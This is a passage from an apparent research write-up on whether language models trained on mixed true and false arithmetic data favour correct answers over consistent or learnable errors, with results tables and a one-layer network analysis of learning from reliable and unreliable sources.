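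The second test varied the number of constants in a single false rule. The false answer to a multiplication was $ab$ plus a number from a table of 1 to 64 entries, and a longer table takes more bits to store. As the table grew, the largest model's share for the correct answer rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when measured against the one false answer in the data, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when measured against every answer the table could produce. This was a second negative control, so compression remains a possible interpretation without direct support.

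The shortest table is an exception to the main result. It has one entry, so the rule always adds the same number and is about as consistent as a false rule can be, yet models of every size still gave the correct answer more than half the probability. Krestnikov has no tested explanation. The rule may conflict more with the surrounding text than the other false rules do, because it corrupts only the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct.

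Another result suggests that such conflicts matter. When the problems included checks that linked them to other kinds of task, the smallest model ranked the correct solution above the consistently false one in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. Krestnikov did not apply the corrected measure to this condition. If the result holds, these experiments are more like IML, where the model learns less from the false definitions because they conflict with the QA pairs.

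### When the model can predict the error

Another experiment kept the set of possible errors fixed and varied only how errors were selected from it. In the learnable version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten table entries was added to the correct product. The models had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

| How the data chose the error | Share for the correct answer |
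|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a calculation that no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By two or three digits | 47.6–49.2% |
| By one digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer's share therefore fell from about 5 points above the baseline to about 7 below it when the model could learn to predict the error. Models of the same sizes trained without errors scored above 96%, so the earlier problem of small models spreading their probability has little effect here.

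At 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the specific false answer that the rule selected, so the results do not establish that the models preferred the learnable falsehood. Roughly combining the averages gives 43% of the probability to the correct answer, 24% to the selected false answer and about a third to the other possible errors. A model that had fully learned both rules would split its probability evenly between the correct answer and the selected false one. The correct answer's low share may therefore reflect a half-learned rule that made the model less sure of that answer. The random and learnable conditions also used different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at arithmetic.

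Still, none of these results shows that models favour truth over an error they can learn to predict. A model that inferred trustworthiness only from agreement within its data would be unable to tell that a large, consistent body of text was false. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that a model's preference for one kind of source tracks how much that source agrees with the majority.

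### Would the hidden variable change later learning?

These experiments show what models predict after training on a mixture. Only the Alpaca result involves further training, and none of the experiments tests whether a model would learn more from a new statement because it seemed to come from a reliable source. Testing this would require a second training stage like the one Krasheninnikov and colleagues used.

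Experimenters could adapt the four-token texts for this without adding a tag. Once the network has learned the truth direction, they would train it on new facts, some following a familiar truth ("France, Paris, bgn, Darwin") and others a familiar falsehood ("France, Rome, qwe, Curie"), and then test it on bgn and qwe alone. If the hidden variable controls learning as the latent-source account proposes, the network should predict Darwin after bgn more reliably than Curie after qwe. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

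In the one-layer network, the truth direction would affect these updates in two opposite ways. The gradient for the attention weights is inversely proportional to the length of the internal vector before rescaling. We again set all the coefficients to 1 and ignore position effects and competing answers. When the network predicts a new subject's attribute, the squared length is 2 after a true fact and $2+\frac49$ after a false one, because attention averages over three tokens. One small step therefore strengthens the link from bgn to Darwin about 11% more than the link from qwe to Curie.

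But rescaling also divides the network's prediction by that length. To predict both names equally well, the network needs a link from qwe to Curie that is about 11% stronger than the one from bgn to Darwin. The training losses for the two tags were essentially equal in the main IML experiment. At equal losses, this mechanism alone would favor the unreliable source, so finding a truth direction in a model is not enough to predict which source it will learn more from.
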